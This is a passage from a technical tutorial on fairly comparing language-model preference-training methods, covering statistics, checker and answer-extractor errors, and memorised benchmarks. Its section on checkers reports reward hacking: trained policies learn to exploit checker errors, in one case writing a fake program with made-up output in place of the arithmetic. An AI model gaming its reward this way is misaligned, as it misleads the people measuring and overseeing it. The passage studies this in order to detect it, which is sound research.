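A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when two methods are equal. If 19 variants are each as good as DPO and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly different is $1 - 0.95^{19} = 62\%$.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a result needs a p-value below $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. This nearly doubles the number of seeds needed to detect a given gap with the same power. A single main comparison chosen before the experiment does not need the correction. If every variant is compared with the same DPO runs, it also helps to give DPO more seeds than the others, since unlucky DPO runs make every variant look good.

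The count of comparisons should include any left out of the paper, such as those on abandoned test sets or checkpoints. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library with standard routines for paired tests, grouped questions and multiple-comparison corrections, so the calculations take little work.

### Li's comparison across model sizes

Li ran about 240 training runs with the same code and data pipeline. Most used GSM8K's training problems and instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the five main methods that Li ran at both 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Strict scoring requires the prescribed answer format, while flexible scoring also accepts others.

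| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Among the methods Li ran at both model sizes, SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and first at 7B under strict scoring, while supervised fine-tuning drops from first at 1.5B to last at 7B. A version of GRPO did best at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but Li did not run it at 7B.

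In a separate experiment, Li trained DPO and 19 variants at 1.5B parameters with five seeds each. None of the variants significantly beat DPO after Bonferroni correction, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li also tested five 1.5B policies on MATH. The gap between the best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH.

Li concludes that the ranking of methods depends on model size, that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one point, and that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. If so, a new loss that does well on a small model and one task may not do well on larger models or other tasks. The evidence is stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

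Li found that many of the runs with different seeds were identical. The code never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so every run saw the examples in the same order. DPO at 1.5B scored 51.18% with all three seeds before the fix, and 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2% after it. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to between 36.9% and 41.1%. The ranking of the methods did not change, but the original results had shown no variation between seeds and had overstated the scores of two of the five methods.

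Li repeated the runs at 1.5B and some at 3B, but none at 7B, so the 7B column has only one training run per method. SimPO leads DPO there by 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the sampling of questions alone. Variation between seeds would add to that error.

Switching from strict to flexible answer extraction moves SimPO from first place to fourth at 7B, less than a point ahead of supervised fine-tuning. The effect is larger at 3B, where the untrained model scores 10.7% with strict extraction and 62.9% with flexible extraction. Supervised fine-tuning raises the strict score to 18.0% but lowers the flexible score to 44.3%.

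The reversal between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is better supported. DPO trails by 5.3 points at 1.5B but leads at 7B, by 7.4 points with strict scoring and 4.7 with flexible scoring. But the two methods learned from different responses. Supervised fine-tuning used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, while DPO used preference pairs built from the model's own responses. A strong model may gain little from imitating the supplied solutions, so DPO's lead at 7B may not be due to its loss. Fine-tuning a control on the winning responses from the preference pairs would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the training responses.

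**Shared hyperparameters.** Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method in the main comparison and set $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. This is far below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues suggest for SimPO. Li also set SimPO's margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. To meet the margin with these values, the winning response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the losing response's by $\gamma/\beta = 5$ nats, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable on average. SimPO's poor results at 1.5B may reflect these settings more than the method.

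Li also acknowledges that the 7B runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the main runs on smaller models updated all the weights. The two approaches gave similar results at 3B, but Li lacked the resources for full training at 7B.

Among the DPO variants, ORPO had the highest average at 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO. Its p-value of 0.013 passes an ordinary 5% test but fails the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The top scorer among 20 methods has probably been a little lucky, so ORPO's real advantage is likely to be smaller than 4.1 points. But the test had low power, so failing it does not show that the advantage is negligible.

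Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. This cannot be right, because DPO's standard deviation in the experiment was 2.27 points. By the formula above, a one-point gap would need about 80 seeds per method without the correction and about 150 with it. With five seeds and the correction, a variant whose scores vary as much as DPO's must differ from DPO by roughly 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. Only SimPO and AlphaPO differed by that much, and both were worse than DPO. AlphaPO was 8.1 points behind, but its scores varied so much between seeds that the gap failed the corrected test.

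It is also unclear what these standard deviations measure. Li notes that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses under all five seeds, presumably because of the same bug, yet every variant's accuracy differs from seed to seed. Identical policies that always pick their most probable next token should score almost the same.

Showing that two methods are practically equal also takes more than failing to find a difference. One has to choose a margin in advance and show that the confidence interval for their gap lies inside it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses such an equivalence test to show that two network designs differ by less than 0.01 in validation loss. In Li's table, the variant closest to DPO replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss and is only 0.1 points ahead. The 90% interval for this gap, the usual one for equivalence tests, extends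 from about −2.7 to +2.9 points, so even these two methods could differ by more than two points.

**Little effect of training on other tasks.** The methods probably scored close together on MATH because training on GSM8K hardly changed performance there, which is a simpler explanation than a general rule about when methods matter. Li gives no MATH score for the untrained model, but on three general reasoning benchmarks it averaged 59.3% and the trained models between 59.0% and 59.5%, so there was no effect for the methods to differ in. With 5,000 questions and accuracy near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of 0.6 points. This is more than the whole spread between methods, so the change in their order from GSM8K to MATH carries no information.

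To find out how the methods compare on MATH, one would have to train them on MATH.

### Tuning each method separately

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ for each of eight offline methods. On mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.00001 for Cal-DPO to 20 for SimPO. The best value also changed with the model and task. For DPO, it was 0.003 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat data and 0.1 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics.

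After tuning, most of the methods' claimed advantages over DPO disappeared. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the remaining differences mainly to whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores that the policy implies for the winner and the loser, typical losses of the two kinds are

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \quad \text{(pairwise)}, \qquad -\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l) \quad \text{(pointwise)}$$

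Raising both scores by the same amount changes the pointwise loss but not the pairwise loss. In this comparison, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while Cal-DPO and three others are pointwise.

On chat prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, only this one gives so large a gap, so the p-value is $1/70 = 0.014$, the lowest that eight methods can give. However, the test treats the methods as independent, and several of them are closely related to DPO.

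The pattern appears only in some settings. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the results on chat prompts were mixed, and at 7B the pairwise and pointwise methods had overlapping scores on mathematics. At 14B, the pairwise methods averaged 54.6% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the pointwise methods averaged 50.8%. But the best method on GSM8K was a pointwise one, Cal-DPO, which scored 87.6%.

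Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together. They argue that this matters only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because models have capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither pointwise nor pairwise losses work well on hard ones. Their simulations with very small networks gave some support for this, but their language-model experiments had no separate measure of difficulty. Without one, a task could be counted as intermediate whenever the methods differ on it, and almost any pattern of results would then fit the explanation.

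Their results also conflict with Li's ranking at 7B. On GSM8K with the 7B Qwen model, their tuned SimPO scored 78.9%, the lowest of the eight methods, and DPO scored about 83%. They started from the base model, used different training data and sampled answers at temperature 1, so both rankings can be correct in their own settings, but there is still no good reason to expect SimPO to come first in a third setting.

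Tuning each method separately can favour the method with more settings to try, because luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues' search ranges for the Qwen models allow 24 combinations of settings for DPO and 264 for SimPO. If all the settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of one point, the best of 24 would be about 1.9 points too high and the best of 264 about 2.8. SimPO came last on GSM8K despite this advantage. It is safer to choose the settings on one set of questions, retrain with new seeds and report the score on other questions, which a generator can easily supply.

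Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations over four seeds on the mathematics tests, but these seem to capture only part of the variation. The untrained model also has a standard deviation, which must come from differences in its sampled answers because it had no training run to vary. The same is probably true of the trained models. As a partial check against luck, they averaged each method's three best settings at 8B on AlpacaEval 2, and every pairwise method still beat every pointwise one.

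Training procedure can matter as much as the loss. The original version of ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in one stage, reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning the model first and then applying only ORPO's preference term raised this to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Whether DPO easily beats ORPO or the two are about equal therefore depends on which version of ORPO is tested.

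### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, took a third approach and gave each of 17 algorithms the same tuning budget. They tuned three hyperparameters per algorithm, generally trying three values of each, for a total of more than 3,500 training runs. They used each algorithm to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless replies. Another language model judged the responses against those of the starting model.

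IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement-learning method) and imitating the best of several samples did best overall. The study's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so its high ranking is not evidence for offline DPO, which usually does worse than DPO trained on fresh samples.

Despite the thousands of runs, the final evaluation used only 200 prompts. With that sample, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 4.6 points. In the evaluation with the larger judge, GRPO leads on summaries with 75%, and four other methods have 68% or 69%. That lead is not significant in an unpaired test, though it could be in a paired one. The team also estimated that the judge was right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true gap of ten points would appear as only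 four.

IPO and DPO both won 69% of comparisons on summaries, but on helpful and harmless replies IPO won 51% and DPO still won 69%. A test of this change should compare the gaps between the methods on the two tasks, rather than note that one gap is significant and the other is not. The gap grew from 0 to 18 points, and the standard error of that change is about 7 points because it combines the errors of four win rates. The change is probably real for these particular policies, although it stands out partly because it is one of the largest in a long table. Repeated training runs would show whether it comes from the methods themselves.

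An equal budget also does not guarantee equally good tuning. For most algorithms, the best learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the smallest value tried. An even smaller rate might have worked better, and some algorithms might have gained more from it than others.

### A checklist for reading a claimed ranking

1. Find the number of test questions and calculate the standard error. If the questions come from a few templates, count the templates as well.
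2. Count the training runs per method. Scores that are identical across seeds probably mean that the seed had no effect.
3. Look up the untrained model's score on the same test. If training barely changed it, the test cannot rank the methods.
4. Check that the methods learned from the same responses, and find out which version of each method the study ran. "DPO" may mean offline or on-policy training.
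5. Compare the tuning. How many settings did each method get, did the best one lie at the edge of the range, and did the team choose it on the test questions?
6. Count the comparisons, including different test sets and checkpoints, and see whether the winner survives a correction.
7. Rescore the saved responses with a second answer extractor, if they are available. This needs no new training and would have exposed the weakness of SimPO's first place at 7B.
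8. When a paper reports no difference, look for the confidence interval. An interval from −3 to +3 points leaves room for most of the improvements that new methods claim.
9. Before relying on the ranking for another model or task, look for at least one result at a similar size and on a similar kind of task. If there is none, run the two or three leading methods there, with separate tuning and several seeds.

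## Finding errors in the checker and the answer extractor

More questions and seeds reduce random error, but not errors made by the checker. Suppose method A answers 70% of the test questions correctly and method B answers 68%. The checker accepts no wrong answers and rejects none of B's correct ones, but it rejects 5% of A's, perhaps because they are fractions where the key has decimals. A then scores 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% and B scores 68%, so B appears better by 1.5 points. Even rejecting about 2.9% of A's correct answers would erase its lead. With the 5% rejection rate, a larger test set would make B's false lead look more certain.

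### Error rates and the index J

The false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, and the false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A policy with true accuracy $p$ has an expected score of

$$s = (1-\rho^-)\,p + \rho^+(1-p) = \rho^+ + J\,p, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses equally often.

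If both methods have the same error rates, the gap between their scores is $J$ times the true gap, so the better method still scores higher as long as $J$ is positive. With $J = 0.8$, a two-point gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many questions. The order can change only when the error rates differ, as they do for A and B. If the rates are known, the true accuracy is $p = (s - \rho^+)/J$, which for A is 66.5/0.95 = 70%.

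Some papers report the share of the checker's rejections, or of its acceptances, that are mistaken. Out of 1,000 responses from A, the checker rejects 335, of which 35 are correct, so 10.4% of its rejections are mistaken although $\rho^-$ is 5%. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a non-negligible share of accepted responses were wrong with all three types of checker tested. These shares depend on the policy's accuracy as well as on the checker, so they cannot replace $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$.

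### Error rates of answer checkers and unit tests

Rule-based answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on responses to questions from four training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after finding that these agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers ($\rho^-$ = 14%), and on the hardest set 78%.

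The false-negative rate was also higher for stronger models. One checker recognised 92% of the correct answers from two models trained to reason at length, and a much higher share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complex questions that weaker ones cannot, and the checker misjudges those answers. A method that improves a policy can therefore also lead the checker to reject a larger share of the policy's correct answers, so a better method could end up in A's position.

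In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that another checker had rejected, and counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed that it was. By this count, 38.5% of the rejections were mistaken. A manual check of 200 such cases found one error. The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections rather than of correct responses, so it is not a false-negative rate.

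*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests checkers without relying on a judge. It rewrites known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is a mistake. Across four checker configurations, acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answer-rewrite pairs. In the library's default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and such failures are much easier to fix than mistakes in algebra. These rates overstate or understate the harm in any given experiment, because real models do not produce all the rewrites equally often.

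Xin also found a checker that allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted answers that were off by one only when the correct value was at least 10,000. The product of two two-digit numbers is always below 10,000, and the product of two three-digit numbers never is. A researcher who moved from two to three digits to make a long multiplication task harder would therefore also start accepting near misses. For 123 × 456 = 56,088, the checker would accept any whole number within 5 of the product.

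Unit tests usually make the opposite error, accepting a wrong program because no test covers its bug. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects several measurements. Expanding the tests for HumanEval 80-fold lowered pass rates by up to 28.9%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a determined search found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. On MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong, so a stricter test suite can introduce false negatives.

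The kind of program does not determine whether it wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference solution. Language-model judges tend to accept too many answers.

### Random errors during training

If the checker also supplies the training reward, its errors affect what the policy learns, and the effect depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while the probability of a systematic error also depends on something else about the question or the response, such as its format.

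With random errors, a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them is $J$. GRPO's standardisation removes the constant $\rho^+$ and divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to model how accuracy changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, their equation becomes

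$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Accuracy rises towards 100% whenever $J$ is positive, however small, and noise affects only the speed. At $J = 0$ there is no systematic change, and a negative $J$ drives accuracy towards zero.

They tested this on Python problems by randomly flipping verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy started at about 12.8%. After the same number of steps, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

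Two checkers with the same $J$ can still lead to different accuracies. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The standard deviation in the equation may explain part of this gap. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, a checker that rejects 70% of correct responses gives an expected learning speed of about 52% of the clean speed. One that accepts 70% of wrong responses gives 23%, because its rewards vary more.

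The prediction that noise only slows learning does not hold with a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors then also lower the final accuracy, because the penalty keeps its full strength while the reward signal shrinks. In the earlier example with three answers, using the standard objective and $\beta = 0.5$, lowering $J$ from 1 to 0.8 in effect cuts the reward for a correct answer to 0.8, and the best policy's accuracy falls from 28% to 21%. More training would not close this gap, but lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 would.

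These results concern reinforcement learning, and random errors affect preference pairs differently. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, and the researcher drops pairs in which both responses get the same verdict. Every remaining pair of a correct and a wrong response then has the right label, but pairs of two correct responses also remain whenever the checker rejects exactly one of them. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 90% of the time, these would make up 47% of the remaining pairs. If the errors are random, these pairs add noise but favour neither response on average. If the checker rejects a particular format, they consistently train DPO to avoid that format. Comparing DPO with GRPO on an imperfect checker therefore also compares how the checker's errors enter each method's training.

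### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put known errors into an otherwise perfect checker. The task, from Reasoning Gym, was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They set the difficulty so that the models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an error-free checker. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps, using 64 new questions per step and four responses per question. Because the true answer was always known, they could track real accuracy alongside the reward. The table gives accuracy on new questions after training.

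| Checker's error | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

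Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, though OLMo's score fell by 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false negatives in the table had little effect on scores because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic.

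Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted approximate answers, accuracy rose for a while and then stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. By about step 50, nearly every response passed, and the tied rewards left GRPO with nothing to learn from. The polite word also led to a plateau, though responses that used it still contained mostly correct arithmetic.

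The word linked to programming caused a collapse in which the model stopped doing the sum and instead wrote what looked like a program, followed by made-up output. Both words earned a reward regardless of the answer, so the difference came from what the models tended to write along with them.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

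where $S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain the pattern and $A^*(y)$ is the weight GRPO would give response $y$ under a perfect checker. A negative value means that responses with the pattern are worse than average. They then trained 51 OLMo models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Those with a negative one led to collapse if they were common before training, but usually faded away if they were rare. Two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, ended at 2% and 89% accuracy. The first appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses and the second in 5.9%.

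The error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to accuracy after training. In another test, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they erred on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet final accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo. $J$ is also unreliable when errors are systematic. It can start close to 1 because few responses contain the trigger, then fall towards 0 as the policy learns to produce the trigger.

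The pattern held over three seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depended on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned model never produced the programming word, so that error had no effect on it. A trigger that worked only half the time also did little harm. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten prevented most of the loss from a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two.

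Errors in real checkers are often milder. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for MBPP inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out tests. The share of wrong programs that passed also did not grow over 800 steps. They caution that the evidence covers few model families, since 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

When two methods train on the same flawed checker, the one whose model first learns to exploit an error will have the higher reward but may have lower accuracy. On-policy methods seem more vulnerable because they can generate more and more responses that trigger the error, whereas an offline method trains only on those in its fixed pairs. Egashira and colleagues tested only variants of GRPO, so how DPO would compare is still unknown.

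A team cannot find a checker's errors by studying the training logs more carefully. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a checker that accepts every correct response. The checker would give the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so the training and its logs would be the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the team needs separate information about which responses are correct.

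### Gains that come from where the answer is written

Most checkers begin with an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the response. If training teaches a policy to put its answer where the extractor can find it, the policy's score rises even if its answers are no better. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this effect contributes to the gains that reinforcement learning on mathematics produces on tests in other subjects.

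One test question asked for a runner's average speed. The original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but put the letter B inside a `\boxed{}` command, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics training. An extractor that reads only the box counts the second response and misses the first. Over 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points with this extractor. It fell to 9.8 points when Lyu scored the same outputs with a second extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text.

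Lyu calls the difference the format gain:

$$D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}$$

$g_{\text{rep}}$ is the trained model's lead over the original model, measured with an extractor copied from public code, and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the same lead measured with Lyu's extractor, which treats both models alike. In the example, $D$ is 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

The main result covers four pairs of original and trained models with 7 billion parameters, tested on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Lyu used two prompts and four public extractors, and kept the 46 comparisons that had a clearly positive reported gain and outputs the second extractor could read well enough. The average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it was format gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). Among outputs with a readable answer, 27% of those from the original models and 58% of those from the trained models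 contained a box.

The format share was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box, compared with 86% when it did not. Selecting only comparisons with a large reported gain favours a high share, but pooling all comparisons with a nonzero gain lowered it only to 75%.

Lyu wrote the second extractor, so the extractor could have produced the result. To check this, two language models read 2,720 responses and reported the answer stated in each, without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written the response. A third language model settled disagreements. Based on the answers they reported, 77% of the gain was format gain. The sample was too small to tell whether this differs from 82%, and no person read the responses.

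The measured gain varied greatly with the choice of public extractor too. On the 500 ARC-Challenge questions, an extractor that also searches the text for letters gave a gain of only 1.0 point, and one that searches for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. Across all combinations of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points.

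A 32-billion-parameter pair, trained with a different recipe, showed almost no format gain, with a share of 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The original model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained model rarely did so when not asked, so training had not moved the answers into the box. With only one such pair, the cause could be the model's size, its training recipe or the original model's habits.

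The 82% figure also comes from only four pairs of models, all from one family of releases, and the three pairs based on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' makers do not use them for, so the figure does not estimate how much of any published gain is false. An early test on one of the four pairs, with a different prompt, gave a share of 31%. On GSM8K and a subset of MATH, where both models already boxed almost all their answers, extractors that read the last box measured almost no format gain.

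Still, the same problem can affect a comparison of two training methods, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the answer format of its example solutions, while DPO on the model's own responses can preserve the format the model already used. The effect can be large. The score of Li's untrained 3B model differed by 52 points between strict and flexible extraction. Following the requested format may be a legitimate part of the task, but then it should be scored separately.

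### Auditing a comparison

An audit can begin before any training. The auditor generates a few hundred problems at each difficulty level and gives the checker the reference answers, then the same answers in equivalent forms, such as with a final full stop, an extra line break or a thousands separator, or as a fraction instead of a decimal. The auditor also tests answers that should fail, including near misses, wrong signs and empty responses. The allowed forms are decided beforehand from the prompt, since rejecting a percentage is not an error if the prompt asked for a fraction.

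A checker's crashes should be counted separately from its rejections, because a crash needs a different repair from a wrong rejection. One checker in Xin's study gave no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers and accepted all the rest.

After training, researchers can save the full text of every test response and score it again with a second extractor. They can then record how often each extractor finds an answer for each method and for the untrained model. If the rates differ between methods, the ranking may depend on format. The second extractor should return nothing when a response states no answer, because a very permissive one can make matters worse by guessing. In an early test, one of Lyu's extractors found answers where none existed in 10.0% of the original model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's.

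The next step is to read responses from each method, both accepted and rejected, without knowing which method produced them. On a synthetic task the reader only has to note the answer each response gives, because a program supplies the correct one. Suppose the checker accepts 665 of A's 1,000 responses and rejects 335, and someone reads 100 from each group. If 10 of the 100 rejected responses are correct and none of the 100 accepted ones is wrong, the estimated accuracy is 69.9% and the estimated $\rho^-$ is 4.8%.

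That sample is too small to show whether a two-point gap between the methods is real. The estimate from the rejections alone has a standard error of 1.0 point, and a sample of 100 accepted responses could contain no mistakes even if the error rate were about 3%. It is more efficient to read every response to the questions where the checker passes one method and fails the other. There may be only 200 of these in 1,000, and they produce the whole gap. A random sample of the remaining questions is still necessary, because the checker may have given both methods the same verdict when only one was right.

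Experimenters should read samples from both the start and the end of training, since a policy may have learned to trigger an error that was rare at first. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at these two points, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the training reward. A single error rate for the whole experiment would have hidden the problem with A and B. The report should give each method's score, extraction rate, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, with intervals, and state the checker's version and settings.

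If the audit finds an error, researchers should correct the checker and rescore every method's saved responses. This is enough if the checker was used only for testing. If it also labelled the preference pairs or supplied the reward, the policies were trained on its errors and need to be retrained with the corrected version.

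## Ruling out memorised answers and gains from meaningless rewards

Even with a checker that makes no mistakes, researchers can credit a method with learning that did not happen. The model may have seen the question and its answer during pre-training, or almost any further training might have raised its score. Auditing the responses would uncover neither problem, because the answers are correct.

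### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with five different rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table gives the gains over that score.

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
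| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a `\boxed{}` command | 13.8 |

The coin-flip rewards produced almost three-quarters as much gain as true rewards. A coin flip amounts to a checker with $J = 0$, for which Rad and colleagues' model predicts no systematic learning.

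The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse, although true rewards did help OLMo. The age of the test questions also mattered. On the 2024 AIME questions, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and true rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training data ended, true rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

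Part of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses included code, which it could not run, so it wrote the output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy depended only on whether a response included code, this increase would add about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

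Shao and colleagues tested this by making each response begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 64.4%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points on MATH-500. The untrained model's score is therefore an unreliable baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with a few worked examples, which is an easy comparison to run.

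### Testing for memorised questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pre-training data contained the test questions. They gave each model the first 60% of a question, let it continue with the most probable token at every step, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Test set | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
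| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score is slightly higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with the complete questions and its official prompt. On LiveMathBench, the two models correctly answered only 2% and 1% of the truncated questions.

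The newer sets show that being good at mathematics is not enough for a model to guess how a question will end. But a low completion rate does not rule out memorised answers, because a model may have learned an answer from a paraphrase of the question. Showing too much of each question also makes guessing easier. With 80% visible, both models completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on the newer Qwen3-8B and found the same pattern, while Llama and OLMo showed no sign of memorisation. Memorisation in Qwen models may affect some comparisons of preference methods. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at 14 billion parameters using a Qwen 2.5 model tested on 500 MATH problems. Wu and colleagues did not test that model, but a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model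 from the same series reconstructed 21.2% of MATH-500.

### Rewards on newly generated arithmetic

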